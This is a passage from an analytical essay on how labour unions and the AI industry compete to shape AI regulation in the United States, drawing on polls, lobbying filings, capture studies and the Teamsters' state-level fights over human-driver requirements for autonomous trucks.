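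Several of these demands would help people outside the unions. A right to appeal hiring decisions, for example, would help job applicants rejected by a program, who have no union at that employer. Other demands would strengthen the unions themselves, such as a place in publicly funded AI research and a preference for union-run training. The demand for human review also has no end point, because the principles don't specify how accurate a system must be before it could decide alone.

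Some leaders go further than the document. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* describes an event at which union presidents joined Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on AI data centres. By contrast, Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that building-trades unions already benefit from data-centre construction.

Unions have already won some of these terms in contracts. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one term on automated monitoring or management. The most common terms required notice, and the least common let workers see the data. Close to half of the members didn't know whether their contract covered the subject, a poor result for unions,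 which are supposed to give workers a voice.

### What the polls show

The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* (May 2026) reports that more than 90% of working people favour protections from AI and that they "overwhelmingly trust unions" over either political party to deliver them. The AFL-CIO sponsored the poll, and David Binder Research carried it out.

The firm questioned 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 union members, according to *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* in People's World, a left-wing labour paper. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents, but the reported margin of error of 2.9 points fits the smaller number.

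Some 95% agreed with a proposal to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on matters affecting a worker's employment, and 94% wanted to "fight back against misinformation". Few people seem likely to object to either. None of the items that People's World lists mentions a higher price, a longer wait or a less accurate decision. On trust, 38% rated unions positively and 12% negatively, leaving half with no clear view. Unions were well ahead of the Democrats (17%), the Republicans (10%) and employers (6%), but 38% is far from overwhelming.

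The AFL-CIO also worked with Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, in a union newsletter, reports that 85% of respondents said workers must know if AI is monitoring them, 79% wanted meaningful human oversight and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers use AI. These figures deserve less weight because the newsletter gives neither the sample size nor the full questions.

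Independent pollsters find a smaller lead for unions. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) asked 1,001 adults by telephone how much confidence they had in various institutions. Of these, 26% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in organised labour, compared with 20% for large technology companies and 17% for big business. The question was about labour in general, not AI.

Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence* reports 71% approval of unions in an August survey of 1,200 adults. But 73% of Democrats and only 19% of Republicans wanted unions to have more influence. The AFL-CIO reports much smaller gaps between the parties, of 3 to 6 points, on transparency, oversight and worker voice. Many Republicans seem to want these protections without wanting stronger unions to provide them.

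In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll on who should read medical scans, 81% of respondents preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that most people wanted the human even if the AI tool had proved more accurate. Because the public also wants human review of scans, a union's demand for it is not, by itself, a sign that the union is protecting its members' income. But people can ask for a second reader in a poll without having to pay for one.

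### Where the interests coincide and where they part

A group's interest is most likely to match the public's when the same hazard threatens both. In nursing homes during the pandemic, infections passed between staff and residents. Adam Dean and colleagues reported in 2022 that Covid-19 deaths among residents were about 11% lower in unionised American homes than in other homes, and infections among staff were about 7% lower. The comparison allowed for many differences between homes, but unionised homes might still have been better run to begin with.

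A study by Aaron Sojourner and colleagues (2015) deals better with that problem by comparing nursing homes where a union narrowly won an election with homes where it narrowly lost, which should have been much alike beforehand. The unionised homes then employed fewer staff, and the quality of care didn't clearly change. How much unions benefit outsiders probably depends on the danger, and infection is unusually favourable to the argument because it endangers both staff and residents.

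Unions want employers to be accountable but often resist accountability for their own members, so their interests diverge from the public's when the members themselves are the hazard. Dhammika Dharmapala and colleagues studied Florida, where a 2003 court decision gave sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively. Violent misconduct among deputies then rose by about 40% relative to city police, whose bargaining rights hadn't changed.

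AI will raise some issues on which unions and the public want the same thing, and others on which their interests may conflict. Both have good reason to want somebody answerable when software fires a worker, or when a company passes off a machine's output as a person's. But lorry drivers dislike being watched by cameras that check whether their eyes are on the road, and those cameras may make other road users safer. A nurse's right to override alarms protects patients when an alarm is faulty, but it could also protect a nurse who ignores a correct one.

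Unions and professions protect the public least reliably on price, access and entry to a trade. Customers bear the cost of their members' higher pay. A person who can't afford a lawyer or lives far from a doctor may prefer an imperfect program to nothing. Newcomers whom a rule keeps out of a trade have no vote in its union or professional society. Such an organisation can neglect all these people without anyone in it being cynical, because they take no part in its decisions.

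### Workers without a union

Most American workers also lack union representation. About 10% of wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, half the rate in 1983, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate was about a third in the public sector and 6% in private firms.

Union membership is especially low in many jobs that AI is likely to change first. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that language models would affect programming and writing most and manual work least. In the federal figures, only about 3% of workers in computing and in sales are union members, as are slightly under 10% of clerical workers. Teachers are a large exception, with about a third in unions. Hertel-Fernandez found a similar mismatch for automated monitoring, where contract terms were most often reported in different sectors from those where workers reported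 the most exposure.

Non-union workers want a say. In a survey of more than 18,000 workers by Gallup and its partners, 71% thought they and their colleagues should have at least some influence over new technology at work, while 37% said they had it. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *2026 Labor Day Fact Sheet* (2026), 43% of non-union workers would vote for a union. But in *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips expects organising filings in 2026 to finish about 22% below their 2024 peak.

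Union contracts do little for non-union workers, but a union that campaigns for a law on AI in hiring can represent a programmer who isn't a member. The programmer has no say in what the union asks for or gives up to get a deal. Non-union workers therefore depend on the union's priorities, as the citizen groups in Walker's survey depended on what their patrons cared about.

### What the cases should show

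If organised workers protect the public, we would expect them to spend money and bargaining strength on rules that save none of their own jobs, such as crash reporting, disclosure and liability for faulty systems. Refusing to let a machine qualify by passing a test is a less certain sign of self-interest, because the public also likes having a human present. A group that trades away disclosure to keep its staffing rule shows that it values the staffing rule more.

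If organised workers protect the public, rules should also depend more on how dangerous a technology is than on how well the workers are organised. Patients, passengers or audiences covered by a rule should suffer fewer injuries, errors or deceptions than similar people elsewhere. If the opposing view is right, most of the benefit should go to the groups' own members, as higher pay or safer jobs.

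Publicity should help organised workers when the public shares their demands. Client politics works best when few voters are paying attention, but these groups should do better under public scrutiny, and the rules they win should survive after the costs become clear. The argument fails if limits on AI mostly pass quietly and lose support once voters learn what they cost.

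## The case that the AI industry is the strongest lobby

Truckers and actors are organised, but so are the companies building the technology that threatens their jobs. On the third view, the AI industry is the concentrated interest best equipped to shape the law. A few firms expect to collect much of the profit from advanced AI, and a single rule could cost any of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

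These firms hardly have a free-rider problem. Suppose five equal firms face a rule that would cost them $1 billion in total, and a $10 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $100 million to the industry and $20 million to each firm, so any one firm would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. In the earlier example of 5,000 workers, a worker thinking only of personal gain had no reason to give even $50.

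### A race against the industry's growth

The industry's advantage may also grow over time. The Stanford economist Steven Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, compares regulating a new technology to a race. Governments don't yet know the right rules for AI, so they can't impose them while the industry is young. Laboratory tests reveal only part of what a technology does to society. People discover most of the harm by using it, so regulators learn faster when the industry grows faster. But a growing industry also gains political power, and by the time regulators know which rules are needed, it may be able to block them.

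Slowing the industry down doesn't solve this problem by itself, because regulators would also learn more slowly. Nor can regulators rely on the companies to tell them about the dangers, because the companies hope to profit from the technology. In earlier work with the economist H. Li, Callander found that competition between the firms makes this information even harder to get from them.

He follows Olson in thinking that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, directly or through things that win votes, such as campaign money. This power has four sources: numbers (how many voters work for the industry, its suppliers and its customers), message (how much sympathy the public has for the group), money, and coverage (whether the group's voters live in places that matter under the electoral system).

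AI developers have far more money than unions but are rather weak in other respects. They employ few people for companies of their value, and the leading ones cluster around San Francisco, in a state that neither party seriously contests in presidential elections. Data centres are in many more congressional districts, but people living nearby often dislike them. The developers' message is also weak, since only a fifth of Americans told Gallup that they had much confidence in large technology companies. These weaknesses could shrink as more businesses and their staff come to depend on AI.

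One of Callander's two proposed remedies is to stop market power from turning into political power, for example by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong. Overruling the agency would require a law, which usually takes 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate. He would prefer a new agency, but a legislature could also put a single existing one in charge, so that companies couldn't shop around for a friendly regulator. He suggests that the finance industry might look different if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the misconduct of the 2000s. The bureau is an awkward example, since the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work in February 2025. He also accepts that an industry may capture the agency that regulates it.

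His other remedy is to shape the industry so that no firm has every source of power. The law could separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message. With luck, the firms would then lobby against each other and, in doing so, reveal what they know about the technology. But a trade association could bring the separated firms together, and companies would fight such a law as hard as any other.

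The steps of the argument are plausible, but it includes no estimate of how fast regulators learn or how fast the industry's power grows. It also leaves out the opposition that comes with growth. The accidents that teach regulators about a technology also alarm voters, so an industry may gain opponents as quickly as it gains money.

### What the filings show

Companies that lobby the federal government must file regular reports on how much they spend and which issues they lobby on. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

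Older technology companies still spend more. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, puts Meta's spending in the same quarter at $5.9 million, the most of any large technology firm. Meta's revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so it takes in $5.9 million about every 15 minutes. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives a total of $41.8 million for 11 technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026. That total is 10% higher than in the first half of 2025, but it includes lobbying on every subject, such as children's safety online.

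Counts of lobbyists give a better idea of who is trying to influence AI policy in particular. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying filings for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists reported working on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups hired 82% of the total, and unions, universities and advocacy groups hired the other 18%.

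These figures exaggerate the AI industry's strength in two ways. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and most of the corporate clients were not AI companies. Software and services firms accounted for only about 30% of corporate lobbying on the subject. The 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists included Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. Companies that buy AI, or whose films can be used to train it, don't always want what its developers want.

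AI companies also lobby against each other. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects in the second quarter. Anthropic has supported tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has opposed them. Adding the two companies' spending therefore overstates the lobbying power behind any one position.

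In other respects, the filings leave out a good deal. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, a person doesn't legally count as a client's lobbyist if they spend less than 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive can have dinner with senators without registering. The filings also omit advertising, grants to think tanks and the industry's donations to political groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave these groups more than $180 million before the midterm elections.

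Spending is a poor guide to success. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often. Usually policy did not change. The first finding should encourage a union that is short of money, but the second helps the AI industry more, because an industry that faces few federal rules wins whenever Congress does nothing. Tanglis and O'Grady blame lobbyists for the lack of federal regulation, but Congress lets most bills die, including many that nobody lobbies against.

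### How companies influence policy

If money doesn't explain much, the industry's influence may come from what officials hear and whom they trust. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society in early 2024. They counted a policy as regulatory capture only if it harmed the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so lobbying alone didn't qualify.

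In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss and how they think about them. Companies might argue that regulation means losing a race with China, for example, or turn a political argument into a technical one. One expert compared the second tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. Nine experts mentioned control over information, such as OpenAI's decision to publish less about its GPT-4 model than about earlier ones. Only four considered political donations an important channel at the time.

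The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts partly reflect what was on the list. They didn't speak to anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Even so, most of these fairly critical experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes capture hard to identify, because people must agree on the public interest before they can say that a policy harms it.

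*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion, urging the public to treat capture as an emergency. The researchers identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification for giving the industry its way was that regulation stifles innovation. But one of the largest categories covers companies that evade existing laws or stretch their meaning, for example on copyright or privacy, and a company that breaks a law has not necessarily influenced it. The researchers also state that they did not measure how much capture occurs.

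### What companies tell regulators in writing

Anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule, and agencies must consider the comments. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to bury officials in technical material that only the companies can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The agencies had received 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, copies of form letters and a few other files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results against a sample they had labelled by hand, and compared comments of equal length.

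Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as the businesses did. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. About 38 organisations of various kinds made 55% of all self-citations.

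The study is good evidence that AI companies are not overwhelming regulators with citations, but it doesn't show that they lack influence. A company can describe its own system without citing anything, and regulators may need that description more than another research article. Companies can also make their case in private. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed any rule, partly because many of the proposals haven't led to one. They cite Alexander Love's finding that agencies leave the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time when they mention a comment.

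The exclusions also remove much of what ordinary workers sent. An animation artist and a small business owner, for example, each sent a version of the same form letter, objecting in almost identical words that AI companies had trained on their work. Earlier research suggests that form-letter campaigns rarely affect the final rule, so removing them was reasonable. It also suggests that a union can't win a contest over regulations that gets little public attention by sending thousands of letters.

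### Weaker rules or rules that hurt rivals

Some critics say that the AI industry weakens or blocks rules, while others, like the R Street Institute, suspect its leaders of welcoming rules that hurt smaller rivals. A rule that costs every firm $5 million a year would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $50 million 10%. Callander adds that the first companies in a market can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, and so discourage later ones from trying anything different. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the big companies don't need to capture the rules because the rules originate with them.

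The interviews by Wei and colleagues lend more support to the accusation that AI companies weaken regulation than to the accusation that they use it against competitors. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed the second accusation. One of the three thought it made no sense because training a leading model already cost a billion dollars, which keeps out small rivals without any help from the law. Another, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might like to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up.

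The design of a rule can help show why a company supports it. A company that wants to keep rivals out would probably prefer a rule that imposes high fixed costs and doesn't exempt small firms. Rules that fall mainly on the largest developers, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does, do little to keep new firms out. A company might also back a mild federal law because it would preempt stricter state laws. It could then truthfully say that it supports regulation while facing less of it.

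### Quiet politics and noisy politics

The United States has drug-safety and clean-air laws, so companies do not always get their way on such questions. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper thinks business power depends on how many people are following the issue. For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers of large companies cared intensely about these rules, which most voters found dull. In each country the outcome was close to what managers wanted, whichever party governed. Politicians and journalists who knew little about takeovers deferred to the managers, who often sat on the committees that drafted the rules.

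Executive pay is also a technical subject, but it makes voters angry, and politicians were more willing to challenge managers over it. A politician who expects voters to notice an issue has a reason to learn about it and oppose the companies in public. The companies' expertise and private access, which matter most when an issue gets little public attention, then lose much of their value.

In 2025 many AI companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The proposal attracted wide attention, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order with a similar aim, which needed no vote in Congress but can't by itself override a state law.

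Gunnar Trumbull, who studies consumer politics at Harvard Business School, disputes Olson's theory more directly. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that diffuse groups such as consumers and patients often win, because a policy needs a justification that outsiders accept. A small, well-organised group looks suspicious, so it usually has to find allies who can connect its demands to a public purpose. In the United States, for example, campaigners for poor households came to see access to credit as a matter of fairness and sided with banks that wanted to lend more. French campaigners were more likely to see debt as a danger, and France kept tighter limits on lending.

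Trumbull's alliances resemble Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, but Trumbull thinks the Baptists matter more. AI companies could build such an alliance with patients who want cheap medical advice, just as a union could build one with parents who worry about driverless lorries. The theory's weakness is that almost any successful policy has a persuasive justification in hindsight. There is also evidence against it. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with what happened to 1,779 policy proposals. Once they allowed for the views of rich people and organised groups, the average voter's opinion made almost no difference. But their comparison covers quiet issues as well as noisy ones, and the rich and the average voter agree on most things.

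### What draws attention and how long it lasts

Disasters and scandals are the most reliable way to draw public attention to an issue that few people are following. By the summer of 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, and his bill was in trouble. Then newspapers reported that a federal reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. By October Congress had passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The scandal was about safety, but it also got this requirement passed. It did less to address Kefauver's original complaint, high prices, and the main measures to lower them did not become law.

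People may also notice an issue because they regularly see its cost, or because a party thinks it can gain from the issue in an election. POGO reports criticism of AI from across the political spectrum, over job losses, electricity prices, data centres' water use, children's learning and human survival. But people who are angry about their electricity bills may never hear about a clause on automated scheduling. General hostility to AI is therefore only a start for unions, which also need voters to notice their particular demand.

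In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem usually fades. People are alarmed at first and confident of solving it, then realise how much a solution would cost and gradually lose interest. The chance to pass a law may therefore last only a few months, as it did in 1962, but laws and agencies created in that time often survive. The 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work is still in force.

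Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame a small number of companies. Repeated layoffs and rising power bills might keep AI in the news for similar reasons. A feared catastrophe that hasn't happened is less likely to hold attention for years.

Publicity can help companies fight regulation. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of cars working for Uber. The company added a feature to its app that showed customers how long they might have to wait under the limit, and the city backed down. The city imposed a cap in 2018, after several drivers had killed themselves and the public had heard more about drivers' debts and low pay. AI companies with hundreds of millions of users could try the same tactic, and it would probably work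 best against a rule that made a popular product slower or more expensive.

Even after a public campaign wins a new law, an agency usually has to define its terms and decide how strictly to enforce it, long after most voters have stopped following the subject. Companies can afford to send someone to every meeting where these decisions are discussed.

### What unions could win

If the AI industry is the strongest lobby, unions should win little when the public isn't paying attention. They might get a study commission, advance notice of new software, or protection in a trade that matters little to the leading AI companies. They should rarely win a rule that raises costs for the whole industry. If a state does pass one, we would expect the companies to try to delay it, narrow it during rule-making or persuade Congress to preempt it.

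Public attention should help unions more than companies, because it partly makes up for unions' lack of money. A union should therefore do best soon after a scandal or a crash, with a demand that voters already understand, such as a requirement for a human driver or an actor's right to their own face. It should also quickly get the result into a statute or a signed contract, because a company's promise or an agency's temporary order would be easier to reverse once attention had moved on.

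A union's success also depends on who opposes it. A film studio or trucking company that buys AI has its own reasons to resist a union, but the company that developed the AI may not think it worth getting involved. Unions should therefore get better terms from a few employers than from legislatures where the big AI developers are active. If unions repeatedly won strict, lasting limits in obscure proceedings despite those developers' united opposition, the AI industry could not be the strongest lobby.

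## Self-driving trucks and the Teamsters

Since 2023 the Teamsters have fought over driverless vehicles in about a dozen state legislatures, which makes trucking a good test of whether an organised group can get the rule it wants. Large majorities of legislators have voted for bills requiring a human operator on board, but none has become permanent law. The union has done much better at stopping bills that would allow driverless vehicles on the road.

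### Driver-in bills since 2023

California's AB 316 would have required a human driver aboard any self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Require Humans in Autonomous Trucks* notes that this threshold covers UPS delivery vans as well as the largest trucks, and that few legislators voted against the bill. The next year's AB 2286 was nearly identical. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that most of the other bills never reached a governor.

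| Bill | Votes | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | Passed both chambers with few votes against | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Passed both chambers | Newsom vetoed it |
| Kentucky HB 7 (2024), a wider bill with a driver clause | House 61–31, Senate 20–18 | Governor Beshear vetoed it; legislature overrode him, 58–40 and 21–15; driver clause written to end on 31 July 2026 |
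| Colorado HB 25-1122 (2025) | House 55–9, Senate 27–8 | Governor Polis vetoed it |
| Bills in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas (2025) | – | Failed |
| Alaska (2026) | House unanimous | Stalled in the Senate |
| Colorado HB 26-1286 (2026) | House 59–4, Senate 27–8 | Polis vetoed it |

Gavin Newsom of California and Jared Polis of Colorado are both Democrats, and unions are among their party's main supporters. In 2023 Newsom argued that a 2012 law already let California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) write safety rules for autonomous vehicles. His own economic development office had warned that the bill would push self-driving companies out of the state. In 2024 he pointed out that 35 other jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy autonomous trucks (Lockridge, 2024, *California Autonomous Truck Ban Vetoed by Governor*). Polis argued both times that requiring a human driver could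 hold back technology that would make roads safer. Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* adds that he thought Colorado's existing task force on autonomous vehicles was working.

A governor has more reason than a legislator to resist the union. Almost every legislator has truckers in their district, as Gerald Ford's colleagues in Congress knew in 1971, but a governor takes more of the blame if a growing industry leaves the state.

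Colorado's legislature had the votes to override both vetoes, but it had already adjourned when Polis issued them. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 44 of 65 representatives and 24 of 35 senators, and both bills had passed with more than that. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), the second bill cleared its first House committee on 18 March and then spent about seven weeks in the appropriations committee, although it would have cost the state only $14,357 in its first year. The Senate passed it on 12 May, in the last days of the session, and Polis vetoed it on 28 May. The 2025 bill followed much the same timetable.

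By 2026 legislators knew that Polis had vetoed a similar bill, so a vote in favour pleased the union and was unlikely to change the law. The margins may therefore overstate how much legislators wanted the rule.

The second Colorado bill would have fined a company $1,000 for a first offence and doubled the fine for each later one, so a tenth offence would have cost $512,000. The requirement would have expired in September 2031, which we would not expect if unions mainly protected income. The chief of the state patrol would have reported beforehand on whether to keep it. However, the bill would have prevented Colorado from collecting the most useful evidence, because no truck could have run there without a person aboard. The state patrol could have counted how often that person had to intervene, but would have needed other states' records to judge trucks that drove alone.

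California's bill is less clear evidence of what the union would accept. Newsom said his office offered several rounds of amendments in 2024 and that the bill's supporters rejected them. Without the wording of those offers, it is hard to know whether the supporters turned down a reasonable safety standard or a token one.

### Kentucky's temporary rule

Kentucky appears to be the only state to have required a human driver aboard autonomous trucks, and the Teamsters opposed the bill that did so. HB 7 legalised fully autonomous vehicles but required those with a declared weight above 62,000 pounds to carry a qualified driver until 31 July 2026.

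The driver requirement looks like a concession that helped the rest of the bill pass. Governor Andy Beshear had vetoed a similar bill in 2023, and the legislature let the veto stand. LexingtonKY.news' *Driverless vehicles could hit Ky. highways this summer* describes the requirement as one of the few major differences in the 2024 version, and reports that the sponsor, Josh Bray, thought it unnecessary. A House committee added it, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 7* (2024). The Senate then passed the bill 20 to 18, so one senator changing sides would have stopped it.

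Legislators tried and failed to strengthen the rule. The House defeated an amendment to cover all commercial vehicles, and a senator withdrew another that would have kept the requirement until 2035. When Beshear vetoed the bill, Teamsters leaders asked the public to help sustain the veto, according to Autobody News' *Kentucky Vetoes Driverless Vehicle Bill Amid Safety Concerns*. The legislature overrode it a week later, which in Kentucky takes only a majority of all members in each chamber.

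Kentucky law required a driver in the state's largest trucks for about two years, when few companies were ready to run them without one. After that period, the same law also let a line of electronically linked trucks travel with a driver in the first truck only. A bill that would permanently bar driverless vehicles needing a commercial licence was in a House committee in January, according to LegiList's *HB 223* (2026).

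In a May 2026 letter to Colorado senators, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) wrote that no state allowing autonomous vehicles required a human observer aboard. This overlooked Kentucky's requirement, which still had more than two months to run.

### Bills the union has stopped

The union has had more success when trying to stop bills. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* reports that in 2026 it helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. By early May such bills had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026), which attributes this to groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO. Those groups made arguments about jobs, road safety and local control.

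Other drivers have done the same. In Massachusetts, the App Drivers Union represents about 70,000 people who drive for companies such as Uber. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless ride services after meeting that union and other labour leaders.

These results may overstate the union's influence. State legislatures, like Congress, let most bills die, so the bills it "helped to defeat" might have failed anyway. A 2026 Iowa bill that only barred driverless shipments of hazardous goods died too, even though a similar rule has had wide support in Congress. Several of the blocked bills were also mainly about robotaxis, so trucks may have been a minor issue. The effect of a defeat also varies by state. Washington already allowed tests of heavy autonomous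 trucks, so the union stopped a further step there, but testing remained legal.

Polls reported by interested groups suggest that the public sides with the union. Jenkins cites a March 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobby group for stricter vehicle rules, in which 85% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks. A Teamsters press release cites a January survey by Impact Research, in which 78% of Illinois voters opposed driverless heavy trucks and a majority named safety as their main worry. People who are concerned may not want a ban, and neither reported result shows how people weigh the risk against cheaper freight. Even so, the polls give legislators little reason to fear voting with the union.

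### Trucks in the 2017 federal bill

One of the union's earliest successes came in Congress. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars, but it excluded commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds. A few weeks later, a Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, with the same limit. The trucking companies' main association had asked senators to include trucks, and Ken Hall, a Teamsters leader, had testified against including them.

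The House may have left trucks out of its 2017 bill as much because of how its committees divide their work as because of lobbying. The Energy and Commerce Committee handles vehicle safety, while Transportation and Infrastructure handles the operation of commercial trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Energy and Commerce wrote the bill. In the Senate, one committee can handle both subjects, so the omission of trucks from the Senate bill is better evidence of the union's influence.

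Neither bill became law, so the union avoided a federal statute on driverless trucks. Texas and other states could still allow them, however, and companies built their businesses there.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

A legal default is what the law allows if a legislature does nothing. Colorado law already permitted autonomous vehicles, so the Teamsters needed a new statute, and the industry remained free to operate each time a bill failed. Where state law forbids driverless vehicles or leaves their status in doubt, the companies need the new statute, and the union benefits when bills fail.

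The side that wants a new law has to win at every stage. Suppose a bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then get the governor's signature. If its supporters have a 70% chance at each of these five stages, it becomes law 0.7⁵ of the time, or about 17%. If a union's bills and a company's bills both faced these odds, about five in six would fail. The calculation exaggerates the advantage of blocking a bill over passing one, because a bill that does well in one chamber is more likely to do well in the next. Still, a governor's opposition is enough to stop a bill however popular it was in the legislature, as happened four times in California and Colorado.

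Research by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues on 98 issues in Washington is consistent with this. Policy on about six in ten of those issues hadn't changed after four years. Legislators have little time, so supporters of a change must first persuade them to take up the subject, while opponents often need only raise doubts. The researchers also argued that existing policy already reflects the strength of the groups that fought over it in the past, so the side with more money now has no automatic advantage. Their cases were all federal. State sessions are shorter and less crowded with lobbyists, but a short session also makes it easier to delay a bill until the session ends.

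Fernandez and Rodrik's model of uncertain gains helps to explain why legislators are so receptive to the union. Suppose driverless trucks would affect 1,000 drivers. Of these, 400 work locally and know that they would earn $5,000 more a year, because cheaper long-distance freight would bring more local deliveries. The other 600 drive long distances. Eventually, 200 of them would move into local work and also gain $5,000, while 400 would lose $5,000, but nobody can tell in advance who would gain.

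Each of the 600 long-distance drivers has a one-in-three chance of gaining $5,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing $5,000, for an expected loss of about $1,667. All 600 therefore oppose the trucks and outvote the other 400 drivers. Yet if the trucks came anyway, 600 of the 1,000 drivers would be better off, and drivers as a group would gain $1 million a year. Everyone would then know whether they had gained or lost, and a proposal to ban the trucks would lose by 600 votes to 400.

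Fernandez and Rodrik argue that the same people can reject a reform beforehand and defend it afterwards. If that holds for trucking, bills requiring a human driver in the cab should be easiest to pass before driverless trucks arrive in a state, and hard to pass once technicians, shippers and local drivers depend on them. Texas, where driverless trucks have hauled freight between Dallas and Houston since May 2025, rejected its bill that year. Colorado's legislators, whose voters had seen few such trucks, passed theirs twice. Two states are too few to confirm a theory, and their politics differ in many other ways. The model also treats the drivers as the whole electorate, when they are a small part of it.

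Colorado law permitted driverless trucks, but people were still used to trucks with drivers. Uncertainty about the change helped the union win votes from legislators who thought of human drivers as normal. After the veto, driverless trucks remained legal because existing law already permitted them.

Old rules can also protect jobs by accident. Federal regulations require someone to put warning devices on the road behind a stopped truck, which is impossible if no one is aboard. The law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes long proceedings and litigation over whether a flashing light on the cab could replace them.

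### California's new rules

Until 2026 California was the only state that actively prohibited heavy autonomous trucks, a default that the Teamsters had helped to maintain and that benefited them. But the prohibition was in DMV regulations, which the 2012 law let the agency change. The Teamsters' two bills would have required a driver by statute, which the DMV could not have changed. Newsom vetoed both, leaving the decision with the DMV, which answers to the governor.

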